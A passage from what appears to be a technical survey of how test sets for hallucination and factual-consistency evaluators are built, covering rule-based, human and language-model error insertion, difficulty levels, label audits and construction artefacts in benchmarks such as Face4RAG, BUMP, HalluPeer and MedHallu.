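FactCC uses altered sentences to train a classifier, whereas GO FIGURE uses altered summaries to test existing evaluators. Gharsallah and colleagues report that GO FIGURE inserts varying numbers of errors into summaries and measures whether an evaluator's score falls as the errors increase. ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap, sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) instead used targeted transformations to build AdvFact, a collection of 24 test sets, and tested six leading evaluators on it.

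Even swapping one place for another can fail to make a sentence wrong. *CLIFF* (2021), which uses wrong summaries to train summarisation models, replaces "Flintshire" with "Bettisfield", a name from the same article, in a sentence about where an owl was found emaciated. Bettisfield is a village that was historically part of Flintshire, so if the article says the owl was found there, the altered sentence is correct.

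Rules can handle only what a program can recognise, such as names, numbers, pronouns and verbs. *CLIFF* swaps entities because over 55% of the errors that misused source material in its annotations contained named entities, but many did not. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) considers the reliance on rules a bottleneck for FactCC, since rules can hardly simulate every kind of inconsistency. FactCC's classifier beat an entailment baseline by about 20%, with a weighted accuracy of 72.88%, but it failed on summaries that reworded the article heavily.

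Face4RAG has nine error types. Rules work well for producing contradiction, entity inversion and some conceptual substitutions, but logical errors are much harder to produce this way. A program could replace "and" with "because", but it could not check whether the new sentence is plausible or whether the reference supports the causal claim.

### Edits by people

A person can recognise a necessary condition or an unsupported cause, and can change a sentence without making it absurd. People wrote all the errors in BUMP, by Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023). Gharsallah and colleagues describe it as 889 pairs of news summaries, each consisting of an original and a version that a person changed as little as possible to introduce a single error of one of seven types.

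An evaluator should score the wrong summary in each pair lower than the correct one. Since the two are otherwise almost identical, length, topic and style can't explain a difference in their scores, as they could with unrelated answers. BUMP found that the evaluators best at separating wrong summaries from correct ones overall were not always the most reliable within pairs. This can happen when some articles get low scores regardless of the summary. For example, an evaluator might give the correct and wrong summaries 0.9 and 0.8 for one article, and 0.5 and 0.4 for another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the wrong summaries from the correct ones.

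Human editing is slow, however. BUMP has an average of 127 pairs per error type, and anyone who wants a similar test for legal or medical answers has to pay people to write new pairs.

Ma and colleagues chose human writers because they found that errors written by models differed systematically from those written by people. This is a good reason to distrust models as imitators of people, but a weaker reason to prefer human edits when testing RAG evaluators, which in use must catch errors made by language models.

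### Edits by a language model

A prompted model can make subtler changes than a rule can, and it costs much less than a person. Gharsallah and colleagues combine a model with a parser, a program that analyses grammar. The parser marks objects, modifiers, times and quantities in a correct answer but skips grammatical subjects, because changing them can ruin a sentence. The pipeline then drops any phrase that shares a content word with the question. A model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the pipeline keeps a set share, such as the top 80%.

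A model then replaces some of these phrases with false but plausible ones of the same kind, such as one gas with another. It must list two or three alternatives for each phrase before choosing one. This method controls how badly the answer is damaged, but it does not target a specific type of error.

To check the quality of the edits, the team had a human expert write similar variants for 20 questions. Two evaluators compared the expert's and the model's versions without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fitted the intended level of damage. Among the 80 pairs with errors, both evaluators accepted both versions in 32, preferred the model's version in six, and preferred the expert's in three.

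Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that the model's edits were not inferior to the expert's. The result is only modest evidence for this, because the evaluators' agreement was close to chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.113). The conclusion is also compatible with BUMP's finding, since two edits can be equally acceptable and still be different kinds of mistakes.

Not every model can insert errors on request. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, compared two ways of producing wrong summaries to train evaluators:

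- In direct corruption, a model writes a faithful summary and then introduces a specific error into each sentence.
- In indirect corruption, the model rewrites the source document so that each sentence contradicts the original, and then summarises the rewritten document faithfully.

Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, struggled with direct corruption. Training on its direct edits raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful sentences) by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 points for its indirect edits and 9.6 points for direct edits made by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B.

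Indirect corruption is easier because the model only has to write a contradictory document and summarise it. But it is a poor way to produce a chosen type of error, because the designer doesn't control which of the document's changes reach the summary. It also can't easily produce a subtle fault, such as presenting a necessary condition as sufficient.

Another option is to change the evidence instead of the answer. According to Alfano and colleagues, the training data for an evaluator called MiniCheck includes claims for which a language model wrote both supporting and non-supporting documents. Each of these claims therefore has the same wording in the correct and incorrect cases.

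### Face4RAG's procedure

Xu and colleagues started from WebCPM, a Chinese data set of questions with long answers that draw on web pages. They had GPT-4 rewrite the data set's answers for every error type. The prompts contained instructions and worked examples, and GPT-4 also had to explain its changes, which was meant to keep the edits to the chosen type of error.

Most error types had one prompt, but contradiction had two because a conflict can lie in a word or in a whole statement. For word-level contradictions, GPT-4 selected words in the answer and replaced them with antonyms. For sentence-level contradictions, it wrote a new answer that contradicted the reference. For hallucination errors, the team produced answers at three levels of difficulty.

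The prompts for other types produced errors such as a conflation and a causal confusion. In the conflation, the original answer says that inorganic chemicals in sunscreen reflect or scatter light and organic ones absorb ultraviolet rays, while the wrong answer says that both kinds do both. In the causal confusion, the original answer says that big data is coming into wider use "with" the rapid development of information technology, while the wrong answer says that the wider use of big data led to this development.

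Xu and colleagues treated the resulting labels as provisional and had 12 annotators check the answers. An annotator split each answer into segments, judged whether each segment was consistent with the reference, and gave evidence. The team then combined the verdicts into a label for the whole answer. The check catches edits that failed to introduce an error, and working by segment makes an annotator less likely to overlook a small change in a long answer.

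The annotators judged only consistency, so the type label still comes from the prompt. Suppose Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for causal confusion and it wrote a plain contradiction. The annotators would correctly mark the answer as inconsistent, and it would still be labelled causal confusion. The paper also gives no figure for agreement between annotators.

The paper's totals show that the synthetic wrong answers usually contain more than one inconsistent segment. The synthetic set has 6,737 segments, of which 44.2% are inconsistent. If all of these are in the roughly 905 wrong answers, each wrong answer has 3.3 inconsistent segments on average. The same calculation gives 2.0 for the inconsistent answers that the six models wrote without instructions to make errors. Some of the difference must come from sentence-level contradictions and off-topic hallucinations, which can make most of an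 answer wrong. An evaluator therefore often has several chances to flag a synthetic answer, and may flag it for a segment that doesn't contain the intended type of error.

The number of answers also varies greatly by type. The recall percentages in the paper imply the following counts, which add up to 905.

| Type of error | Negative samples |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 199 |
| Entity inversion | 162 |
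| Contradiction | 137 |
| Overgeneralization | 112 |
| Conceptual substitution | 70 |
| Conflation | 63 |
| Confusion of necessary with sufficient conditions | 50 |
| Other logical fallacy | 43 |
| False inclusion | 41 |
| Causal confusion | 28 |

The paper doesn't explain why some types have more answers than others, even though GPT-4 did the rewriting for all of them. Rewrites may have failed more often for some types, or the team may have selected more answers of other types. Causal confusion has only 28 answers, so each one changes an evaluator's recall on that type by 3.6 percentage points.

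### HalluPeer's pipeline

*HalluPeer*, which inserts errors into reviews of scientific papers, searches for suitable places in a much more elaborate way. The search begins with a tree of 265 nodes, which divides the nine broad categories into the 205 specific types in up to two steps.

Three language models (Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1) each built a tree by repeatedly dividing the nine categories. The team used Qwen's tree as the base and kept a node only if at least one other tree contained a similar one. This removes categories that only one model produced. The description of each final type also serves as the instruction for making the error, so a mismatch between the definition and the edit is less likely than with separate texts.

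The pipeline then works through the reviews as follows.

1. A language model compares each human-written review with the meta-review, which summarises the reviewers' assessments of the paper. The pipeline keeps only reviews that the model confidently judges to agree with it.
2. A model tags each sentence by its subject, such as novelty, evaluation or clarity. The pipeline then tests which of the nine broad categories could apply. An error of number, for instance, requires a number in the sentence.
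3. Within the suitable categories, a model checks each specific type and rejects those that would be unnatural in that sentence.
4. Qwen3-32B rewrites the sentence according to the description of the chosen type.
5. The same model compares the new sentence with the original and discards it if the two mean the same. The remaining sentences take their labels from the tree.

The data set pairs each of its 1.03 million sentences with just under ten of the 205 error types on average, or about 5%, for a total of about 10.1 million pairings. This selectiveness is probably the pipeline's main advantage over giving a model every answer with every prompt.

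The final check can pass a sentence that is still correct, because it compares the new sentence with the old one, not with the scientific paper. Suppose a review says that a method was tested on photographs of birds, and the edit changes "birds" to "dogs". The edit passes because the meaning has changed, but if the paper reports tests on both, the new sentence is still correct. The check also doesn't confirm that the error is of the intended type. And since one model both writes and checks the edits, it may fail to catch its own mistakes.

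### How construction fails

Some correct answers contain nothing that the chosen type of error could alter. For example, an answer that lists the dates of four treaties has no causal claim to reverse. A model could add a causal claim instead, but the result may be nonsense, or a hallucination error if the claim brings in an outside event.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) inserts errors into scientific papers to test automated reviewers, and restricts each type of error to suitable passages. It allows circular arguments, missing cases and similar faults of reasoning only in proofs, so these make up just 221 of the benchmark's 3,365 errors and appear in two of its eight fields, mathematics and computational complexity. This restriction makes the labels cleaner, but the benchmark doesn't test whether reviewers notice circular arguments in fields such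 as economics.

An edit can also produce an error of a different type from the one intended. Face4RAG's example of conceptual substitution changes a sentence to say that people pay attention to the "organic quality" of their diet rather than to a "balanced diet". The original doesn't mention organic quality, so this could just as well be a hallucination error. Such mislabelling can distort the recall measured for a type with few answers. If seven of the 28 answers labelled as causal confusion were really easy contradictions, an evaluator that caught those seven and missed every true causal error would still have a recall of 25% for that type.

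Other edits change almost nothing. In one answer from Gharsallah and colleagues, US vice presidents have cast tie-breaking votes "a total of 264 times". In the first damaged version, this becomes "approximately 264 times", which is vaguer but hardly false. The later versions contain errors, such as a wrong date and a wrong number of votes, but the question was who breaks a tie in the Senate, and even the most damaged version correctly names the vice president. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator that checks consistency should flag a wrong date anywhere, while one that checks whether the question was answered correctly could reasonably be lenient.

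A partial edit can make an answer contradict itself. Another answer from the same data set says that Stephen Foster created the song "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair" and that Foster composed it while thinking of his estranged wife. The edited version credits Henry Bishop in the first sentence but still names Foster as the composer in the second. The likely cause is the rule against changing grammatical subjects, since "Foster" is the subject of the second sentence but not of the first.

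One of *CLIFF*'s methods, which deletes words and has a language model fill the gaps, produced a similar contradiction about an owl that was "found dead in London" and "is now recuperating well". An evaluator can reject such an answer without looking at the reference, so catching it does not show that the evaluator compares the answer with the reference. The designer could replace "Foster" with "Bishop" throughout the answer, which removes the contradiction but makes the edit larger and may add further errors, since Bishop had a different wife.

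Finally, the original answer may already have been wrong. An evaluator could then flag the edited answer because of the old error and get credit for finding the new one. Someone has to check the original too, or at least confirm that the edited answer has errors only in the segments the edit changed, because the edited answer will be inconsistent with or without the old error.

HalluPeer uses a comparison with meta-reviews to reduce this problem, but acknowledges that meta-reviews are not factual ground truth. The problem may be small there anyway, since experts found only about one error per 58 authentic reviews. Answers written by language models would be much riskier starting points, because the six models in Face4RAG often made errors.

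### An audit of inserted errors

Nguyen and colleagues checked their errors more thoroughly than the pipelines above do, and then audited a sample by hand. A program first marks suitable passages in 74 papers, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview writes the errors along with an explanation of why each is wrong. Another program removes edits that change nothing, overlap with others or break the formatting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answers four questions about each remaining edit:

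- Is the edited passage well formed when read alone?
- Is there specific evidence to judge it against, such as a value or definition elsewhere in the paper, or does the passage itself contain an obvious flaw of method?
- Does the edit contradict that evidence or introduce such a flaw?
- Is the change merely cosmetic, or does it look like a typing error?

An edit is kept only if the first three answers are yes and the last is no. The third question is worded differently for each family of errors, so it partly checks the type of error as well as whether there is one. For a reasoning error, for example, Claude judges whether the edit breaks the chain of inference. Claude must also quote the words that show the error. Of the 3,670 edits that Gemini wrote, 3,365 (about 92%) remained after all the checks and the removal of duplicates.

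One of the researchers then examined 40 of the surviving edits, ten from each category.

| Category | Valid errors out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Local changes to formulas and numbers | 8 |
| False claims | 7 |
| Faulty reasoning | 9 |
| Faulty experimental design or analysis | 9 |

Of the 40 edits, 33 (82.5%) were valid errors, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. Most of the problems had two causes. In some formulas, the program had marked only part of a number, so the edit turned 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> into the meaningless 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> 10<sup>−6</sup>. Some false claims did not clearly conflict with any identifiable passage, so they were unsupported but not provably wrong. In Face4RAG, such claims would count as valid hallucination errors.

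The researcher judged 33 of the 40 edits valid, but the sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. The researcher saw the original text, Gemini's explanation and Claude's evidence before deciding, which may have made doubtful edits look more convincing. A second person who saw only the edited paper would have tested the edits more strictly.

Even so, the audit helps to interpret the benchmark's scores. The best automated reviewer, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the inserted errors. If the 82.5% figure holds for the whole set, a perfect reviewer that flagged only clearly valid errors would score about 82.5%, not 100%. Faulty test items could then account for much of the best reviewer's shortfall.

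Wrong labels do less harm in training data than in a test set, where each one directly affects the score. Alfano and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their corrupted summaries are unfaithful or that their faithful ones are correct. Yet when they replaced half of the synthetic examples with human-labelled ones, the gain in balanced accuracy fell from 10 to 8 points. The human-labelled examples came from a different collection of texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, but it shows that an evaluator can learn from imperfect labels.

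Their filter for training data would also be unsuitable for a test. They keep an example only if the evaluator being trained reaches the expected verdict within a few attempts. This removes some wrongly labelled examples, but also sound ones that the evaluator finds too hard, which are the most informative in a test. The benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues has a milder form of this risk because Claude checks its errors. They note that the models that write and check the errors may share biases with the models under test, so the surviving errors may be those that language models notice easily.

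Checking the types by hand would take fairly little work. For Face4RAG, someone who had not seen the prompts could label 20 answers from each of the ten groups, 200 in total. If that person often chose a different type from the one specified in the prompt, recall on that type would need a warning or would have to be measured again on new answers.

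## Setting how hard the error is to find

Errors of the same type can differ greatly in how hard they are to find. Suppose a reference gives the maximum dose of a drug as 40 mg. An answer that says 4,000 mg and one that says 45 mg both contradict it, but an evaluator may catch only the first. Its recall on contradictions then depends on the share of large and small errors in the test set.

Small errors matter because RAG systems make them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) classifies 59 errors that experts confirmed in answers about heart disease. Wrong numerical thresholds made up 42.4% of them, changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation 23.7%, and invented attributions only 10.2%.

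### What makes an error hard to find

How hard an error is to find depends at least on the size and plausibility of the change, the amount of correct text around it, the length of the reference and the number of errors in the answer.

Larger changes are usually easier to find. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested how well several statistics calculated from a language model's internal activity detect wrong answers of three degrees of severity. Every statistic detected the more severe errors better.

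An error's plausibility depends partly on where the wrong material comes from. In *BUMP* (2022), a dataset of summary pairs with human-written errors, almost all evaluators had more trouble with errors built from the article's own content than with errors that introduced new words. An evaluator can detect a name that appears nowhere in the reference without interpreting the sentence, but it must interpret the sentence to detect that a name from the reference is attached to the wrong event.

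The correct text around an error can make it harder or easier to find. A long, mostly accurate answer gives an evaluator many reasons to approve it, and Gharsallah and colleagues note that detailed answers may need more edits before their meaning changes noticeably. But an error is easier to find when the correct statement it contradicts is still in the text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, on a data set called ContraDoc, a judge it calls pplx had 91% recall for contradictions made by inserting a sentence and 32% for those made by replacing one. Replacements were probably harder to detect because they remove the original statement.

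Long references make checking harder because the evaluator has to find the relevant passage first. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) adds that the evidence for one claim may lie in several distant sections. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of length. The researchers gave five open models a claim and its evidence, padded the evidence with an irrelevant text about llamas to between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens (pieces of words), and moved the evidence through the padding in eleven steps.

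Accuracy generally fell as the text grew, and it was lower when the evidence was in the middle. On one data set, when the evidence came first, Llama 3.1 70B was 84% accurate at 2,000 tokens and 83% accurate at its worst length. When the evidence was 70% of the way through, its accuracy fell from 83% at 2,000 tokens to 64% at 8,000. Qwen3 32B's accuracy varied much less. Real references may be harder than this padding because they contain related names and figures that an evaluator can mistake for the evidence.

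The number of errors has a large effect, because an evaluator that flags whole answers needs to find only one. On RAGTruth, the pplx judge flagged 57% of the responses with one marked error and 96% of those with three or more. If an evaluator catches each error independently with probability *p*, it flags an answer with *k* errors with probability

$$P(\text{flag}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.57 and *k* = 3, the formula gives 92%, so the extra chances could account for most of the difference. Errors in one answer are rarely independent, but the formula still shows how test results can be misleading. Suppose an evaluator catches 30% of individual errors of two types. If answers contain one error of the first type or three of the second, its recall will be 30% on the first and 66% on the second. The second type will look easier, although the evaluator is equally bad at both. Stronger models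 depend less on repeated chances. GPT-6 Sol, for example, caught 91% of the RAGTruth responses with a single marked error.

### Face4RAG's three levels

Xu and colleagues controlled the difficulty of only one of their nine error types, hallucination, which they had GPT-4 write at three levels. The examples below use the invented survey of nurses, whose reference covers sleep, coffee and a sleep programme.

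| Level | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Text that is completely off the topic of the reference | The city's trams carry 40,000 passengers a day. |
| Middle | Text on the topic, but without support | Night-shift nurses took more sick leave. |
| Hardest | Supported and unsupported content mixed in one sentence | Night-shift nurses slept 5.5 hours, drank more coffee and took more sick leave. |

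The error in the mixed sentence is the hardest to detect because an evaluator may find support for the claims about sleep and coffee and approve the whole sentence. This level changes how much correct text surrounds the error, while the step from off-topic to on-topic text changes how plausible the error is.

An evaluator's score on the off-topic level shows little about its ability to check facts. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to measure how close an answer is to the retrieved documents. Their false-alarm rate was 0% when the wrong answers were answers to other questions, but 100% on HaluEval, whose wrong answers stay on topic. A detector that compares only topics could therefore score perfectly on Face4RAG's easiest level and be useless on the other two.

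The paper reports one recall figure for all 199 hallucination errors and doesn't give the number of errors at each level. If the three levels were equally large, an evaluator that caught every error on the first two and 70% of the mixed, partly supported sentences would have a recall of 90%. An evaluator that missed 10% of the errors on every level would have the same recall. Reporting recall by level would show that only the first evaluator has particular trouble with partly supported sentences.

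The knowledge and logical errors have no such difficulty levels. The two prompts for contradiction cover different amounts of text, not different levels of difficulty. Some error types may therefore have low recall because GPT-4 happened to write them more subtly, rather than because evaluators have trouble with that kind of error.

### HALUCHECK's three tiers

The HALUCHECK benchmark uses tiers of difficulty throughout its roughly 43,000 pairs of correct and altered samples in Chinese and English. It has two parts, one of factual texts and one of records of AI agents that plan and use software tools (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*).

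For the texts, the team first measured which details language models tend to get wrong. They took short factual statements from model-written texts, each labeled true or false, and used a program to find the names, dates and other entities in them. For each kind of entity, they calculated the share that appeared in false statements. This share was especially high for numbers and dates, and also notable for people and man-made objects. The measure is rough because a false statement counts against every entity in it. For example, "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1925" counts against Einstein as well as the year, even though only the year is wrong.

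These rates led to three kinds of edit: giving one entity's attributes to another, changing a number or date, and inventing a detail. Three language models from different families made the edits at three tiers, and all three had to approve each result. The paper gives these examples:

- Obvious: an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 and based in Tel Aviv becomes a Norwegian duo formed in 1985 and based in Reykjavik.
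- Moderate: an Indian actress known for Hindi television becomes a Bangladeshi actress known for Marathi television, and joins season 13 of a show instead of season 16.
- Subtle: a song has a different co-writer, dates from 1942 instead of 1941, and stays in the charts for 28 weeks instead of 29. The text also gains an invented citation of *Variety* magazine.

Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and five sizes of Qwen3. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on the altered real texts, about 84% in Chinese and 85% in English, while most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. The paper gives results by tier only as averages over the models. Average recall was 87.5% on obvious errors, 76.7% on moderate ones and 81.6% on subtle ones, counting an answer of "uncertain" as half a detection.

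The subtle tier was therefore not the hardest, probably in part because its pipeline sometimes added an invented detail to a passage that already contained altered entities. The song's text has at least six errors and the duo's has three, and an evaluator needs to catch only one to flag a text correctly. The tiers also don't differ consistently in the number of altered entities, because the team randomly paired them with instructions to change 10%, 25% or 60% of the entities.

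A second possible reason is that some models flag almost anything. Average accuracy was only about 65%, well below the recall on every tier, so the models must have done worse on correct texts than on altered ones. A model that flags most correct texts will also flag most texts with subtle errors, whether or not it detects the errors.

HALUCHECK's text task also differs from evaluating RAG answers. Its prompt tells the model to compare the text with real-world facts and supplies no reference, although some experiments added web search results. Whether a song stayed in the charts for 28 or 29 weeks is hard to remember but easy to check against a reference that gives the number. An error that swaps cause and effect can remain hard to find even with the reference. Difficulty tiers based on what a model is likely to know can therefore misrank errors for a RAG test.

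### Measuring difficulty with a panel of judges

A designer can measure an error's difficulty by counting how many evaluators miss it, instead of assigning a difficulty in advance. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), which concerns errors in computer code, calls the share of evaluators that miss an error the "fool rate". It ranges from 0, when every evaluator notices the error, to 1, when none does.

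*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to grade 10,000 wrong answers to medical questions by difficulty. Three fairly small models were given each wrong answer beside the correct one, without the underlying research text, and chose the one they rated more accurate. A wrong answer was hard if all three models chose it, medium if two did and easy if one did. If repeated attempts to generate a wrong answer produced none that any model chose, the pipeline kept the attempt closest to the correct answer and labelled it easy.

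The team then tested models with and without the research text. The table shows F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

| Evaluator | Research text supplied | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.947 | 0.880 | 0.811 |
| Average of nine other general models | No | 0.674 | 0.517 | 0.412 |
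| Average of nine other general models | Yes | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.716 |

All three panel models are among the nine, so their poor results on hard answers are partly a product of how difficulty was graded. But Llama 3.1 8B was not on the panel, and its F1 without the text fell from 0.679 on easy answers to 0.372 on hard ones. The grading evidently reflects something that different models find difficult. Supplying the text helped most on the hard answers and narrowed the gap between the tiers, which suggests that part of the measured difficulty came from missing knowledge. A panel for a RAG test should therefore be given the reference.

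The hard wrong answers were also slightly closer in meaning to the correct answer. Pandit and colleagues grouped wrong answers by meaning and compared each group with the correct answer. The average cosine similarity between embeddings was 0.715 for groups that deceived the judges and 0.696 for the rest. The difference is statistically significant but small, so distance from the correct answer alone is a poor way to set the difficulty.

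Human difficulty labels don't always match how hard errors are for evaluators to detect, either. On RAGTruth, the pplx judge's recall fell from 71% to 42% on responses whose errors annotators had marked only as subtle. By contrast, the detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, described earlier, found a slightly larger share of the subtle text than of the evident text, for both conflicts and baseless information. The first result is measured in whole responses and the second in characters, but they suggest that an error can be hard for one evaluator and easy for another.

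### A graded series of answers

Gharsallah and colleagues vary difficulty within a single question by making five versions of its answer. They use 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches with answers mostly from Wikipedia. A0 is a correct paraphrase, and A1 to A4 contain progressively more errors. The pipeline divides the phrases it will alter into four groups, each mixing important and minor phrases, and every version keeps the errors of the one before.

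In one answer, the American colonies declare independence from Britain on July 4, 1776. In A1, the date becomes August 5, and in A2, the year becomes 1781. In A3, the federal holiday also becomes "an unofficial event". By A4, the colonies are leaving Spanish rule instead of British rule.

The order of the versions is fairly reliable, because each one adds changes to the previous one, but the steps between versions vary in size. In an answer about Korea, A2 differs from A1 only in changing "the end" of the Japanese occupation to "a shifting" of it, so an evaluator that gives both versions the same score has hardly made a mistake.

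The blind comparison with an expert's versions, described earlier, was partly a check on these levels. With a preference for the pipeline scored as +1 and one for the expert as −1, the average over the 80 pairs was 0.125, above the limit of −0.1 that the team had set for calling the pipeline no worse. But the evaluators agreed on only 41 pairs (51%), and they would have agreed on about 45% by chance, so kappa was only 0.113. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the levels are exact.

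The team scored all 500 answers with each evaluator and calculated two correlations between score and level. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. Kendall's tau measures only whether they are in the right order. For *n* answers without tied scores, it is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs in which the more damaged answer has the higher score, and *D* the number in which it has the lower score. A good evaluator should be close to −1 on both measures. Scores of 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.3 and 0.2 for A0 to A4 give a tau of −1, since all ten pairs are in the right order, but a Pearson correlation of −0.94, since the scores fall unevenly.

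| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Splitting by a language model, verdicts by an entailment classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Same | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Language model as judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Same | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Same | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Same | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
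| Same | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Same | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

The methods that split answers outperformed every judge on both measures. However, the judges were all small or medium-sized open models, and the experiments date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026.

The evaluators also worked from known correct answers (gold answers) instead of retrieved documents. The gold answers were only 250 to 700 characters long, so the evaluators never had to search a long reference. The RAGAS metric here is "factual correctness", not faithfulness. It splits the tested answer and the gold answer into claims and measures how well they match.

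The scoring scale may explain some of the judges' disadvantage. They had to give a whole number from 1 to 5, and the instructions reserve 4 and 5 for factually correct answers. A judge that follows the instructions has only three scores for the four damaged versions, so it must give at least two of them the same score. But scores of 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1 would still give a Pearson correlation of −0.94 for one question, so the scale cannot explain the whole gap.

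RAGAS also benefits from the kind of error inserted, which suits methods that check facts one at a time. Its average score fell from about 1 on A0 to about 0.2 on A4, which is close to the share of marked phrases that the pipeline leaves unchanged (roughly 20%).

### Combining severity with type

Unlike a single wrong answer, a graded series can show how wrong an answer must be before the evaluator lowers its score, and whether the score keeps falling as the answers get worse. For example, two evaluators may both flag A4, while only one flags the wrong date in A1.

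But this series can't show which type of error lowered a score, because several types accumulate in one answer. The version with Spanish rule also has a wrong date, a wrong year and a downgraded holiday, so its low score can't be attributed to any one error. An evaluator that ignored every causal claim could still have a correlation close to −1, because the pipeline isn't designed to reverse causes.

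*GO FIGURE* introduced correlation with severity as a test of evaluators in 2020. It correlated the average score with the number of inserted errors, from one to three, separately for two broad kinds of error. On one-sentence news summaries, ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, had a correlation of −1.00 for errors in entities but +1.00 for other errors, such as negated verbs, so its score rose as more of these were inserted. Mixing the two kinds in one series might have hidden this difference.

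The size of the change in score also matters, because each of those perfect correlations rests on just three averages. If the three rise or fall steadily, the correlation is nearly perfect even when the change is small. BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings, had a correlation of −1.00 for entity errors, although its average fell only from 83.53 with one error to 83.21 with three. An unrelated summary still scored 80.08. A drop of 0.32 points is of little use for deciding whether a particular answer is wrong.

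A designer could combine both approaches by making a separate series for each type of error. For contradictions, the maximum dose of 40 mg could become 45, 80 and 4,000 mg in otherwise identical answers. Overgeneralization also has degrees, since a finding about the surveyed nurses could be extended to all nurses or to all hospital staff. Cause and effect can't be partly reversed, so the difficulty of finding that error has to depend on other things, such as the length of the reference, the amount of correct text around the claim, or whether the answer uses the word "because".

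## Correct answers as controls, and clues that give wrong answers away

An evaluator's false-alarm rate depends on which correct answers the test contains. Suppose a designer takes correct answers straight from an existing data set and has a language model rewrite only the wrong ones. The wrong answers then differ from the correct ones not only in containing errors but also in having been edited by a model. A detector trained on this set could learn to recognise the editing and still score well. A clue that reveals the label without any check against the reference is called a construction artefact.

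An evaluator that is prompted rather than trained on the test set can't learn such clues, but it may still react to them, for example by flagging a sentence because an edit left it awkward. Its measured false-alarm rate may also be too low, because the test includes no correct answers with equally awkward wording.

### Editing the correct answers too

To make Face4RAG's positive samples more varied, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 produce extra correct answers by replacing random words with synonyms, rephrasing whole answers without changing their meaning, or summarizing the reference. These answers partly serve as a control for editing, although the paper doesn't present them as one. The synthetic set has about 394 positive samples, but the paper doesn't report how many are original answers and how many GPT-4 wrote.

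The synonyms are a good control for word-level contradictions, in which GPT-4 replaced words with antonyms, because an evaluator that flags any odd word will flag both. The logical errors have no such control. If "because" or "such as" appears more often in the wrong answers, an evaluator that flags answers containing these words will have high recall on logical errors without checking any logic. The summaries may cause another problem. They probably reuse much of the reference's wording, so an evaluator could approve them on word overlap alone.

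A closer control is a correct answer with an edit of similar size in the same place that leaves the facts unchanged. The table gives examples based on the invented survey of nurses.

| Type of error | Wrong version | Correct version with a similar edit |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Night-shift nurses drank less coffee than day-shift nurses. | Day-shift nurses drank less coffee than night-shift nurses. |
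| Entity inversion | Night-shift nurses slept 7 hours and day-shift nurses 5.5. | Day-shift nurses slept 7 hours and night-shift nurses 5.5. |
| Overgeneralization | Hospital staff on night shifts slept 5.5 hours. | Surveyed nurses on night shifts slept 5.5 hours. |
| Confusion of conditions | Any nurse with a doctor's referral and a year of night work can join. | Only a nurse with a doctor's referral and a year of night work can join. |

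A correct control answer for causal confusion requires a reference that states a real cause. If the reference said that noisy wards shortened the nurses' sleep, then "they slept less because the wards were noisy" would be a correct answer that uses "because", as the wrong answer does.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) applies this idea to summaries. It compares how an evaluator's score changes after people correct a factual error with how it changes after edits that leave the facts alone. Only the corrections should affect the score. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features such as word overlap. Every evaluator did best on the summaries that were easy for this classifier, and even those built to measure consistency struggled with the hard ones. Easy summaries may be easy for any method, so this doesn't prove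 that the evaluators relied on surface features. But a test made up mostly of easy summaries would overrate them.

### Answers on the wrong topic

The simplest clue is that the wrong answer is about a different topic. *The Semantic Illusion*, discussed earlier, shows how much better this can make a detector look than it is. The paper's main detector combined the distance between embeddings, the output of an entailment classifier and a comparison of individual words. For each data set, the paper set the threshold so that the detector caught about 95% of the wrong answers, then counted false alarms.

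| Data set | Source of the wrong answers | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers to other questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3's own errors in biographies | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several models' own errors | 88% |
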